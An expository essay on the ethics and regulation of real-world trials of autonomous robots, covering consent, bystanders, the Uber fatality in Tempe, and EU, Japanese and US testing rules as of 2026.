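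Van de Poel went through three codes for research on human subjects, the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule, and matched their articles to four principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy and be just. Autonomy here means people's freedom to decide for themselves, not a robot's ability to act without direction. He then adapted the duties to technology, changing some of them. Medical codes require the benefits to outweigh the risks, but nobody can weigh the two when the risks are unknown, so he required only that it be reasonable to expect social benefits. He also replaced individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body, because a new technology may affect people whom nobody can list, and requiring everyone's consent would give each of them a veto.

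A majority could abuse such collective approval by sacrificing a few people for everyone else's benefit, so several of the later conditions protect individuals. Schiaffonati applies the whole list to rescue robots:

| Principle | Condition | Example for a rescue robot |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about risks and benefits | Experiment in laboratories first |
| Avoid harm | 2. Monitoring that respects privacy | An operator watches the robot constantly |
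| Avoid harm | 3. Ability and willingness to change or stop the experiment | A large red button |
| Avoid harm | 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible | Soft materials on the outside of the robot |
| Avoid harm | 5. Deliberate scaling up | Small buildings without victims, then larger areas with victims |
| Avoid harm | 6. Flexibility, without lock-in to one technology | Readiness to replace a wheeled robot with a flying one |
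| Avoid harm | 7. No damage to people's resilience | Extra care for victims, who cope less well than trained operators |
| Do good | 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefits | More lives saved, or safer work for rescuers |
| Do good | 9. Clear responsibilities | A named person for each step |
| Respect autonomy | 10. Informed subjects | Lights and sounds that announce the robot |
| Respect autonomy | 11. Approval by a democratically legitimate body | Public approval, since victims cannot sign forms |
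| Respect autonomy | 12. Influence for subjects | Former victims help to plan the experiments |
| Respect autonomy | 13. A right to withdraw | A conscious victim can refuse to let a robot carry her |
| Be just | 14. Protection or special benefit for vulnerable people | Victims are vulnerable but also stand to gain most |
| Be just | 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | A fair order for reporting victims to rescuers |
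| Be just | 16. Reversal of harm, or compensation | Insurance payments |

Simulators and enclosures help meet condition 1, and an enclosure's cameras and stop controls help with conditions 2 and 3. A harmless body helps with condition 4 and a small trial with condition 5. A developer who followed the whole proposal for weak bodies in closed settings would therefore partly meet the first five conditions. The other eleven mostly concern people and institutions, such as who may refuse and who pays for damage, and a harmless body does not help meet them.

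Van de Poel treats each condition on the list as a duty that holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it. For example, an unconscious victim cannot agree to let a robot carry her, but the chance of saving her life is a good reason to go ahead. He gives no formula for this weighing, so two committees could reach opposite verdicts on the same robot. That is a real weakness, although each committee would at least have to state which duty it was overriding and why. A modest benefit, such as a tidier living room, would not justify going ahead without consent.

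### A curious robot in ten homes

A hypothetical company wants to find out what its small home robot does in real households. The robot earns a reward for learning progress and has completed its 1,000 harmless hours in the test kitchen. The company plans to leave one robot in each of ten volunteers' homes for 30 days, running ten hours a day. One adult per home signs a form and receives €500 if she completes the month. The robots send video to the company's data centre, and the engineer who designed the reward reviews it. Each volunteer can stop her robot with a phone app.

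The proposal meets the first condition only for some questions. No simulator or test kitchen can show which unrequested actions a family will resent. But the company can test in its own kitchen whether the robot leaves toys on a hot stove, and it should do so before it tests the robot in anyone's home.

The planned monitoring is not justified, because continuous video from ten homes is far more than the company needs. The robot could store its images locally and upload a clip only when the volunteer agrees. The company would then miss some incidents that nobody in the home noticed, but privacy in a bedroom or a bathroom matters more.

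The stop control is also inadequate, because it is a phone app that depends on the robot's software. Each robot needs a switch that cuts the power to its motors. The company also has to decide in advance what would end the trial. Since all ten robots start with the same model, one burn, or one toy on a hot ring, should stop them all.

The weak arm contains the danger from blows but not from fire. Mounting it too low to reach the worktop or the stove would fix this, but the company would then learn nothing about kitchens. Starting in ten homes at once also fails the condition on scaling up. By the 3/n rule, a month in ten homes after only 1,000 hours without harm could cause up to nine harms on average. If the company began with one home, then went to three and then six, and continued only after a month without harm, the worst stage could cause up to about 2.5 on average.

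The plan is flexible, since the company can collect ten robots in a day and nobody has bought one. It does not make the households less resilient if they keep their smoke alarms and do not rely on the robot to watch a child or a frail relative.

The expected benefit is small but real. Future owners would get a robot that annoys them less, and other developers could avoid the same mistakes, but only if the company publishes its results, including the failures. The trial clearly fails on responsibility, because the engineer is judging her own design. Somebody outside the team should review the incidents and have the power to end the trial.

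Only one adult receives the form, but her partner, children and guests will also be around the robot. They need to know what it records, and each should be able to switch it off. Volunteers should also be able to put rooms and objects out of bounds, which would give them influence over the trial. The payment undermines the right to withdraw, because someone who stops on day 29 loses €500. Paying by the day would remove most of the pressure to stay. Van de Poel introduced public approval for cases in which nobody can list the people affected. Here the company can list nearly all of them, so review by an independent ethics committee seems enough.

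Justice requires the company to leave out homes with toddlers or frail residents at first, and to insure the homes that take part. Insurance can't replace a letter handwritten by the owner's late father, so the robot must not throw anything away. The fee paid to participants may also attract people who need the money and could never afford the finished product. This is a minor concern in a low-risk trial of ten homes, but it would grow with the number of homes.

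The experiment would be justified with these changes, but not as the company wrote it. None of the changes is expensive, and the robot could still act spontaneously. The revised trial would take at least three months instead of one, and its results would apply only to homes without small children and to robots that cannot reach the stove.

### Small steps or precaution

A precautionary approach would hold the robot back for as long as someone can describe a plausible way for it to do serious harm, even if nobody knows how likely that harm is. Schiaffonati objects that this could stop the development of any technology with uncertain effects. The objection holds for a blanket rule, but a narrower precautionary rule can let the trial go ahead while keeping the robot's arm away from the stove.

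Van de Poel objects, more convincingly, that precaution covers only the scenarios people have thought of. For example, guests put used glasses on the trays of drink-serving robots, which nobody would have thought to forbid.

Learning in small steps, however, works only if the harm appears while the trial is still small and people can recover from it. A leak of bedroom video that comes to light a year later meets neither requirement. Experimenters should therefore rely on small steps only for harms that people can notice and repair, and use precaution for the rest. Van de Poel's list is compatible with this, since its last condition is that experimenters avoid irreversible harm where they can.

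### The comparison with vaccines

In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) ask why society is much stricter with medicines than with robots and AI. They argue that even at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to release a vaccine widely and test its safety afterwards. Yet companies routinely test risky systems on members of the public who do not know they are test subjects.

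Their main robotics example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision detection and emergency braking to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour while it tested its own driving software. The software detected Herzberg but did not classify her as a pedestrian, and neither it nor the distracted safety driver braked in time.

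Millar and Heppner propose three principles from medical research:

- **Informed consent.** Developers tell people that they are part of an experiment, explain its purpose and foreseeable risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out.
- **Standard of care.** Test subjects keep the protection they already have. A doctor may not withhold a proven treatment to try a new one, and by the same reasoning Uber should have left the Volvo's brakes on.
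- **Adverse event reporting.** Developers report harms, which could feed public data on side effects and trigger a halt when harms pass an agreed threshold.

Millar and Heppner accept that some technologies need testing in public, and they state that they are not calling for randomised trials or for onerous testing before release. Their position is therefore less strict than the vaccine comparison, which seems to demand that all safety testing be finished before anyone uses a robot in public.

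They are right to stop there, because vaccine developers do not follow such a strict rule either. The main COVID-19 vaccine trials each enrolled tens of thousands of volunteers, who went home after the injection and lived as usual. Rare blood clots linked to the AstraZeneca vaccine were discovered only after millions of people had received it. Vaccine developers also test in small steps and keep learning after release. The ten-home trial is like an early vaccine trial with volunteers, and selling 10,000 robots without it would be like skipping that early trial.

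The comparison fails in other respects. Every dose of a vaccine has the same composition, whereas a robot that keeps learning changes slightly each week, so one successful trial proves less. A vaccine's side effects also fall on the person who agreed to the injection, whereas Herzberg had not agreed to any risk. Van de Poel similarly notes that medical risks usually fall on individuals, while those of technology may be collective. Both differences are reasons for more protection than medicine provides, so they do not support a developer who wants fewer rules. People could wait for safety tests on a vaccine during a pandemic, so they can also wait for tests on a robot that tidies, which is less urgent.

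### When daily life becomes the experiment

Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, doubts that researchers can simply apply medical rules to experiments in everyday places. In public, they often cannot tell whom their experiment will affect, so they cannot ask for everyone's consent or select subjects fairly. This is a problem for Millar and Heppner's first principle, since no one could have asked Herzberg for consent before she crossed the road. Their second principle, the standard of care, is more useful for bystanders because a working emergency brake protects a pedestrian whether or not anyone knows who she is.

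Mollen's central idea is "coupling". An experiment couples two choices when people can no longer make one without the other. On a nightlife street in Eindhoven, researchers spent two years testing whether coloured light reduces aggression. During the test, people could no longer visit the street without becoming research subjects. Coupling becomes more troubling the more the ordinary activity matters, the riskier the experiment is, and the less power people have to separate the two.

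Experiments in homes are among the most serious cases. On the campus of Delft University of Technology, residents live in houses that researchers use to test heating, insulation and smart-home equipment. A resident who wants to leave the experiment has to move out. Mollen argues that having to move out is a penalty, which conflicts with the usual right to withdraw from research freely. The ten-homes trial also takes place where people live, but a family can end it by switching the robot off and asking the company to collect it. A teenager who cannot switch it off is in a worse position, because she would have to leave her own home to avoid it.

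Mollen also objects that the rules depend on who does the research. In a 2012 study with Cornell University, Facebook altered users' news feeds to see whether emotions spread between people. Cornell's review board decided that it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had collected the data before Cornell's researchers became involved. A robot company could likewise skip review for a home trial that a university would have to submit to a committee. Mollen finds nothing in the goals, settings, possible harms or researchers' roles that would justify the difference. He wants ethical oversight for all such research, with rules that fit it, but his thesis only lays the groundwork for those rules.

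Mollen discusses only deliberate research, while van de Poel treats the introduction of any unfamiliar technology as an experiment. Critics of van de Poel's view complain that it makes the word "experiment" too broad to explain much, but the view has a practical advantage for robots. If only deliberate research had to meet ethical conditions, a company could avoid them by selling its robots without studying what happened next, which would leave its customers worse off.

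For the ten homes, van de Poel's conditions, Millar and Heppner's principles and Mollen's concern about coupling all lead to much the same trial, one that people can leave easily, with the existing safeguards in place and an independent observer. They differ more over a robot on a public pavement, where Millar and Heppner would still ask for consent, van de Poel would accept democratic approval instead, and Mollen would look for new rules. Van de Poel's answer is the most workable at present, provided the approving body also insists on the standard of care.

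### Could the robot itself be wronged?

All these conditions protect people. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued that artificial systems might one day need protection too. He called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Nobody knows what makes a system conscious, so researchers might cause suffering without noticing. Software is also easy to copy, so one suffering system could become millions.

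In his account, a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, has states that it experiences as bad, and cannot recognize those states as mere representations. There is little reason to worry that the robot in the ten homes suffers. Its learning reward is one average error minus another, and a low result is not evidence of disappointment. Whether a robot can suffer could become less clear if engineers follow Josh Bongard's suggestion and build machines that sense they might be at risk.

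Critics of Metzinger's moratorium often object that it has no workable boundary. Since scientists disagree about which systems could be conscious, a ban on "knowingly" risking consciousness might cover almost no research or almost all of it. The ban would also give up definite benefits, such as robots that help disabled people, to prevent a harm that may be impossible. These are good objections to a general ban, but they do not show that there is no danger. Learning in small steps would help little, because monitoring could not detect suffering without an accepted test for it.

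It makes more sense for engineers to take a narrower precaution and avoid building pain-like states into a robot when an ordinary damage sensor would do the job. They give up very little by doing so. A test enclosure would not solve the problem, since it protects only the people outside. If the robot could suffer, it would be wrong to assume that a closed setting holds no victims.

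## Consent, bystanders and the law of public trials

Unlike a trial in a closed setting, a public trial needs strangers near the robot. Suppose a university wants to put a tidying robot in the lobby of a public library for ten days. The robot weighs 3 kg and can lift 300 grams. Nobody tells it what to pick up, and it collects whatever it classifies as litter. Twenty volunteers will each spend an hour near it and then answer questions. Another 500 people a day will walk through the lobby, mostly to return books.

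### The ethics application

Researchers first have to persuade an ethics committee. Walters, Woods and colleagues, in *Practical and Methodological Challenges in Designing and Conducting Human-Robot Interaction Studies*, describe this process for trials at the University of Hertfordshire in about 2004. A committee there could object on grounds of privacy, stress or humiliation, physical harm, or the protection of children and vulnerable adults. It could ask for changes or reject a trial.

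Many of the Hertfordshire team's precautions were simple. An operator watched every session and could stop the robot by radio, and a red button on the robot cut the power to its motors. The lifting arm was made of cardboard and stayed well below face height. The children who took part won small prizes but no sweets, in case any had allergies or diabetes.

Walters and colleagues consider it critical to know how a robot will respond "in all physical circumstances". The library robot cannot meet this standard, because nobody can predict every response of a robot that selects its own actions in a busy lobby. The researchers can instead give the committee a list of limits, such as the robot's top speed, the places it cannot enter and the objects it must leave alone. Those objects should include phones and medicines, since the robot might classify a phone on a bench as litter.

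### What a volunteer can agree to

Before the trial, the volunteers need to know its purpose, how long it lasts, what could go wrong, what the robot records and who will see the recordings. They also have to be free to refuse. Walters and colleagues advise stating on the consent form that a participant can leave at any stage, for any reason.

Researchers can't describe in advance what the library robot will do, as they easily could for a robot that serves water. Telling a volunteer that it "may do anything" gives her no information, but she can still agree to limits. The researchers might write in the consent form that the robot can move objects of up to 300 grams, that it will not touch her bag, and that they do not know what else it will pick up. They must include the last point because this uncertainty is the main difference between this trial and one with an ordinary robot.

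This kind of consent can also lapse when the robot's behavior changes. Suppose that on the fourth day the robot starts following people who carry paper cups, because cups often end up as litter. The volunteers agreed to be near a robot that tidies, but they did not agree to be followed. The researchers should stop the robot, explain what has changed and ask for consent again.

### Lifelike robots

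Even a well-informed volunteer may find it hard to act on what she knows. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that robots with faces, voices or lifelike movements trigger social instincts that persist even when people know the facts, just as people get attached to film characters they know aren't real. The paper cites experiments in which people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when its script matched their cultural background, and others in which people followed a robot's guidance even when it meant pouring orange juice over a plant or taking a wrong turn in an evacuation. A lifelike body can also mislead people about the facts, for example if a robot closes its eyes but keeps filming through a camera elsewhere.

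These experiments show that robots can influence people, but influence alone does not make consent invalid. Salespeople and charity collectors use charm too, and most people can still refuse them. The argument that it does is strongest when the robot itself asks for permission, or when someone has to decide whether to leave while it is looking at her. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by having a person ask for consent before the volunteer meets the robot, and again afterwards in another room. A plain design helps less than one might expect. Berzuk and colleagues cite a study in which people attributed emotions to a moving stick.

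### People who only walk past

At 500 visitors a day, 5,000 people will walk through the lobby during the ten-day trial. If it took three minutes to inform each of them and record an answer, the researchers would need 250 hours. The library will be open for 80 hours, so three people working throughout could not keep up. Anyone who refused would also have to stay out of the library.

Asking for consent in advance can also spoil a study. For *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024), Bu, Bremers and colleagues put two robotic trash barrels in New York plazas for a total of 20 hours. Hidden researchers steered the barrels, but people assumed the barrels moved by themselves. The team did not want posters to attract or deter anyone, so it asked for consent only after someone had interacted with a barrel. It recorded spoken consent because a signed form would have been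 the only document linking that person to the study. It did not ask passers-by for consent. US research rules allowed this because the team judged the risk to be minimal.

Passers-by contribute to a public trial even when they don't know it is happening. In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) analysed video recordings and found that the most common response to a robot is a brief adjustment or almost none. Robots get through a street largely because people make way for them, as when a parent pulls a pushchair aside.

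Researchers who cannot get everyone's consent have several substitutes, which protect different things:

| Substitute | What it protects | Whom it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A notice at the entrance | The chance to know about the trial and its cameras | Small children, and anyone who cannot read it |
| A route the robot cannot enter | The freedom to refuse, and physical safety | Wheelchair users, if the route has steps |
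| Approval by the community | Shared interests, such as what the lobby is for | People in the minority |
| Consent afterwards | Control over recordings | Anyone already hurt or frightened |
| A trained attendant | Physical safety | Everyone, if the attendant stops watching |

The separate route comes closest to real consent, because people can refuse the robot and still use the library. When Bu and colleagues moved their robot barrels to a site without enough space, a triangular traffic island with a subway entrance in the middle, people complained that the robots put them at risk.

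Community approval is easy to confuse with the landowner's permission. The New York team had a certificate of insurance and written permission from the business improvement district that managed the site. Such districts mainly represent property owners and local businesses, so the people on the benches had no say. For the library, a public meeting or a vote by the elected council would come closer to the democratic approval that van de Poel has in mind.

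In the lobby, the researchers should provide the separate route and an attendant, and put up a notice with a number to call. They should also delete recordings of anyone who has not agreed to their use. These measures would be enough for a 3 kg robot, but not for a heavy humanoid that could fall across the route.

### From the site visit to the debriefing

Researchers used to pass on most of this practical knowledge by word of mouth. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) collects it in 48 topics, sorted by phase (before, during and after the trial) and by whether they concern the robot, the people in the study or the public site. Each topic is a card with detailed steps on the back. The team began with its own lists of steps and failures, drawn from a combined 42 years of experience in North America and Europe, and then showed the cards to six outside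 experts in one-hour interviews. The interviews mostly led to additions. None of the experts brought a perspective from the global south.

Researchers following the cards for the library trial would visit the lobby at the time of day planned for the trial, test the Wi-Fi in several places and look for floors the robot cannot cross. They would also keep the emergency exits clear and prepare an answer for visitors who ask what the robot is doing. Other cards cover the researchers' own safety, since bystanders are sometimes violent.

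One of the checklist's creators tried it in 2025 in a university rotunda open to the public. The cards helped her team anticipate the building managers' questions and write a guide for the robot's handlers. But the rotunda was more crowded than expected, so the robot moved more than planned, and a motor overheated after several hours. Nobody had tested the robot among so many people. The trial is weak evidence that the checklist prevents failures, because one of the checklist's creators ran it and there was no similar trial without the checklist. The cards also cover only problems that have already surprised somebody. Researchers whose robot acts spontaneously should add a card specifying who decides whether a new behaviour ends the trial.

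During the trial, the attendant needs a stop control that works even when the connection fails. In early tests, Bu and colleagues saw a barrel go out of range and keep carrying out its last command. They added a timer on the motor controller that shut down the motors after one second without a signal. Their robots also moved only while an operator held down a button. The library robot could work the same way, choosing its own actions but moving only while the attendant holds down the button.

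At the debriefing, the researchers tell the volunteers what the robot was doing and reveal anything they had concealed. The New York team also had to plan what to tell bystanders during the trial, because they sometimes started chatting with the hidden operators. After consulting the university's review office, the operators said that the robots were part of a university study and offered to answer further questions later. The library's passers-by will be gone by the last day, so the researchers can only post the results in the lobby. The notice should list the objects that the robot mistook for litter and explain how people can get them back.

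### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) show how the protection for a bystander failed step by step.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, so she was roughly 110 metres away, and a car at that speed can stop in about 30 metres. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was crossing the car's path. It could not classify her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

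With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified a collision as imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at this point to prevent needless emergency braking, and was relying on the attendant to step in. Hard braking at that moment would not have stopped the car in time, but by a rough calculation, the car would have hit her at about 17 miles per hour instead of 39.

The attendant, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road. According to the NTSB, her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It was streaming a television programme, and she looked up about one second before the impact. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one the previous autumn. Cameras recorded the attendants, but Uber's managers rarely checked the recordings.

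The NTSB named the attendant's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising attendants weakly and failing to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors it listed were that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk and that Arizona did not oversee such tests sufficiently.

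The legal consequences were much narrower. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She neglected her job, but Uber had designed it so that one person had to watch the road for hours and react within seconds. The company also chose the delay and the size of the crew, so it deserved more of the blame than the courts assigned it.

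Herzberg had only one of the five substitutes for consent, the attendant. A button that the attendant had to keep pressing would not have helped much, since a person can hold down a button while watching a screen. A second attendant, shorter shifts and a camera that detects when the attendant looks away are better remedies, but they do not replace a working emergency brake.

### European law in December 2026

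The EU's AI Act provides two ways to test an AI system under supervision before it goes on sale. One is a regulatory sandbox, for which the company and a public authority agree on a plan. The other is a test in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the rules for both in July.

Each member state now has until 2 August 2027 to open at least one AI sandbox, a year later than planned. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported on 4 December that EU governments have also agreed on common principles for all regulatory sandboxes. The principles allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, but they are a non-binding recommendation.

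Outside a sandbox, the special testing rules apply to "high-risk" AI. AI in a product generally counts as high-risk if people's safety depends on it and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Test subjects must give informed consent beforehand and receive a dated copy. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, the law firm's copy of the main testing rule, sets out their right to withdraw without giving a reason and to have their personal data deleted. Authorities can inspect a test unannounced. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more.

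These rules are a poor fit for a robot in a public lobby. *Article 60a*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of a newer rule, gives the Act's definition of a subject as a person "who participates" in the test. A woman returning a library book arguably does not participate, so the Act may not entitle her to be asked for consent. The Act also defines a real-world test as a test of a system for its intended purpose, but a robot that sets its own goals has only a vague purpose, such as tidying. The test plan can specify the place, the dates and the people involved, but it cannot list the robot's actions.

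It is also unclear whether a tidying robot's AI is high-risk. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. Tidying is a convenience, but a robot that puts a toy on a hot stove endangers the household. A company could argue that the software worked as designed and merely made a bad choice, and no court has yet decided whether that counts as a failure.

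### Robots that count as machinery

Most robots that do physical work count as machinery. Perlo and colleagues had complained that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation overlapped confusingly. The Omnibus therefore removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until these are in place, the AI Act's sandbox rules do not cover high-risk AI in machinery.

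A new Article 60a fills part of the gap by letting each member state allow real-world tests of such robots. A state that does so must require an agreed plan, qualified supervisors and the subjects' informed consent. However, Article 60a does not require that people be able to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions, as the rules for other products do. The omission is understandable because nobody can reverse a collision, but the lawmakers could still have required reversible actions wherever a robot has a choice.

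Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to the delay. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and does not brake, and which leaves no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. A single set of rules for machines is sensible, but the Commission should have written it before removing the old rules.

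The Machinery Regulation, which takes effect in January 2027, governs how manufacturers design and assess machines, and does not require anyone's consent to a trial. It does limit spontaneous action, because a control system that learns must not make a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Defining the library robot's task as "tidying" would exclude very little, so for a trial among strangers it is better to list the objects the robot may touch, although this leaves it less freedom.

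van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Service Robots*, studied how robots could work in Brussels. They found that the regulation requires human oversight without specifying when or how, which is a problem for a robot that guides visitors with no technician nearby. They also report that permission for city trials too often depends on individual officials' decisions. In Belgium, for example, the transport minister can grant temporary exemptions from the traffic rules for pilot projects.

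### Japan and the United States

Japan has used special zones for robot trials since 2003, when the government approved one in Fukuoka prefecture where researchers could test robots on public roads. Tsukuba later became a zone where people could ride Segways and similar machines on pavements. A zone relaxes a particular rule locally, and officials can then decide whether to change it nationally. Since April 2023, national law has let remotely supervised delivery robots use pavements at up to 6 kilometres per hour after the operator notifies the authorities. A walking humanoid would probably still need a separate permit.

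The United States has no single law on robot trials. Federal research rules require ethical review for government-funded studies, and many universities apply them more widely. But the rules define a human subject mainly as someone about whom researchers collect information, so a robot could knock down a passer-by who was never a subject of the study. Herzberg might not have counted as a subject even if the rules had covered Uber's test. States regulate tests of driverless cars, and their rules differ a great deal. California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public operation, whereas Arizona had welcomed Uber with few conditions. Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests eight days after the crash. Bu and colleagues note that cities such as Pittsburgh and San Jose have run pilots with delivery robots to develop rules before large fleets arrive.

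Each scheme leaves some robots out:

| Scheme | Robots it does not cover |
|---|---|
| AI Act sandboxes | For now, machinery, cars and drones with high-risk AI |
| AI Act real-world tests | Robots whose AI is not high-risk, probably including many home appliances |
| Article 60a | Robots in member states that have not adopted a framework |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Household appliances under electrical or radio rules, road vehicles, machines built for temporary laboratory research |
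| Japan's special zones | Robots outside the zone, or inside homes, where traffic rules do not apply |
| US federal research rules | Company trials without federal funding, unless the company volunteers |

If a legal scheme doesn't cover a robot, the scheme's duties usually don't apply, so lack of coverage rarely prevents a trial. In the United States, for example, no federal agency would have to approve a curious robot's safety before a company tested it in a family's living room.

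### Who pays for an injury

Under the AI Act, a company remains liable for damage it causes during a real-world test or in a sandbox. If a company in a sandbox follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it is not fined under the Act, but it still has to compensate anyone it injures.

The injured person may have trouble proving her claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software as well as hardware and does not require victims to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A prototype on trial may not have been put on the market or into service, in which case a visitor who trips over the library robot would have to rely on national law and would often need to show that somebody was at fault. Fault is hard to prove when the robot chose the action itself and only the company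 can read its records.

Authorities could solve this by granting permits only to trials with insurance that pays injured bystanders without proof of fault. The premium for a small robot should be low. If no insurer will cover a trial at a reasonable price, that is a good reason not to hold it among strangers.

### Does a sandbox prove that a robot is safe?

Critics object that regulatory sandboxes lend official approval to a product without technical proof that it is safe. The AI Act partly supports this objection. A company that completes a sandbox can get a written record of what it did and a report from the authority, and the bodies that later assess the product are supposed to take these positively into account. The Omnibus also lists faster access to the market among the aims of sandboxes. A customer who reads that a robot "completed a government sandbox" may well think that officials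 tested its safety.

A short trial cannot provide the missing proof of safety. One robot running ten hours a day for six months, the normal limit for a real-world test, collects about 1,800 hours. Even if it harms nobody in that time, under the 3/n rule its true rate could still be as high as one harm every 600 hours. Supervision makes the record more trustworthy without adding hours to it.

The better argument for sandboxes is that officials learn from them too. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the European plans as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) is less favourable, arguing that the same readiness to experiment makes the AI Act less stable. Companies need stable rules, but nobody yet knows what a good rule for spontaneous household robots would be. Officials are more likely to write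 a good one after they have watched a few of these robots.

Sandboxes are therefore worth having if authorities keep the two purposes apart. The final report should state how many hours the robot ran, which software version it used, what went wrong and which situations the trial left out. The authority should also forbid the company to advertise the trial as a safety approval. Most of the protection comes from supervision during the trial, especially if the company needs permission for every important change. An Arizona official with that power could have asked Uber in autumn 2017 why one attendant per car was now enough.
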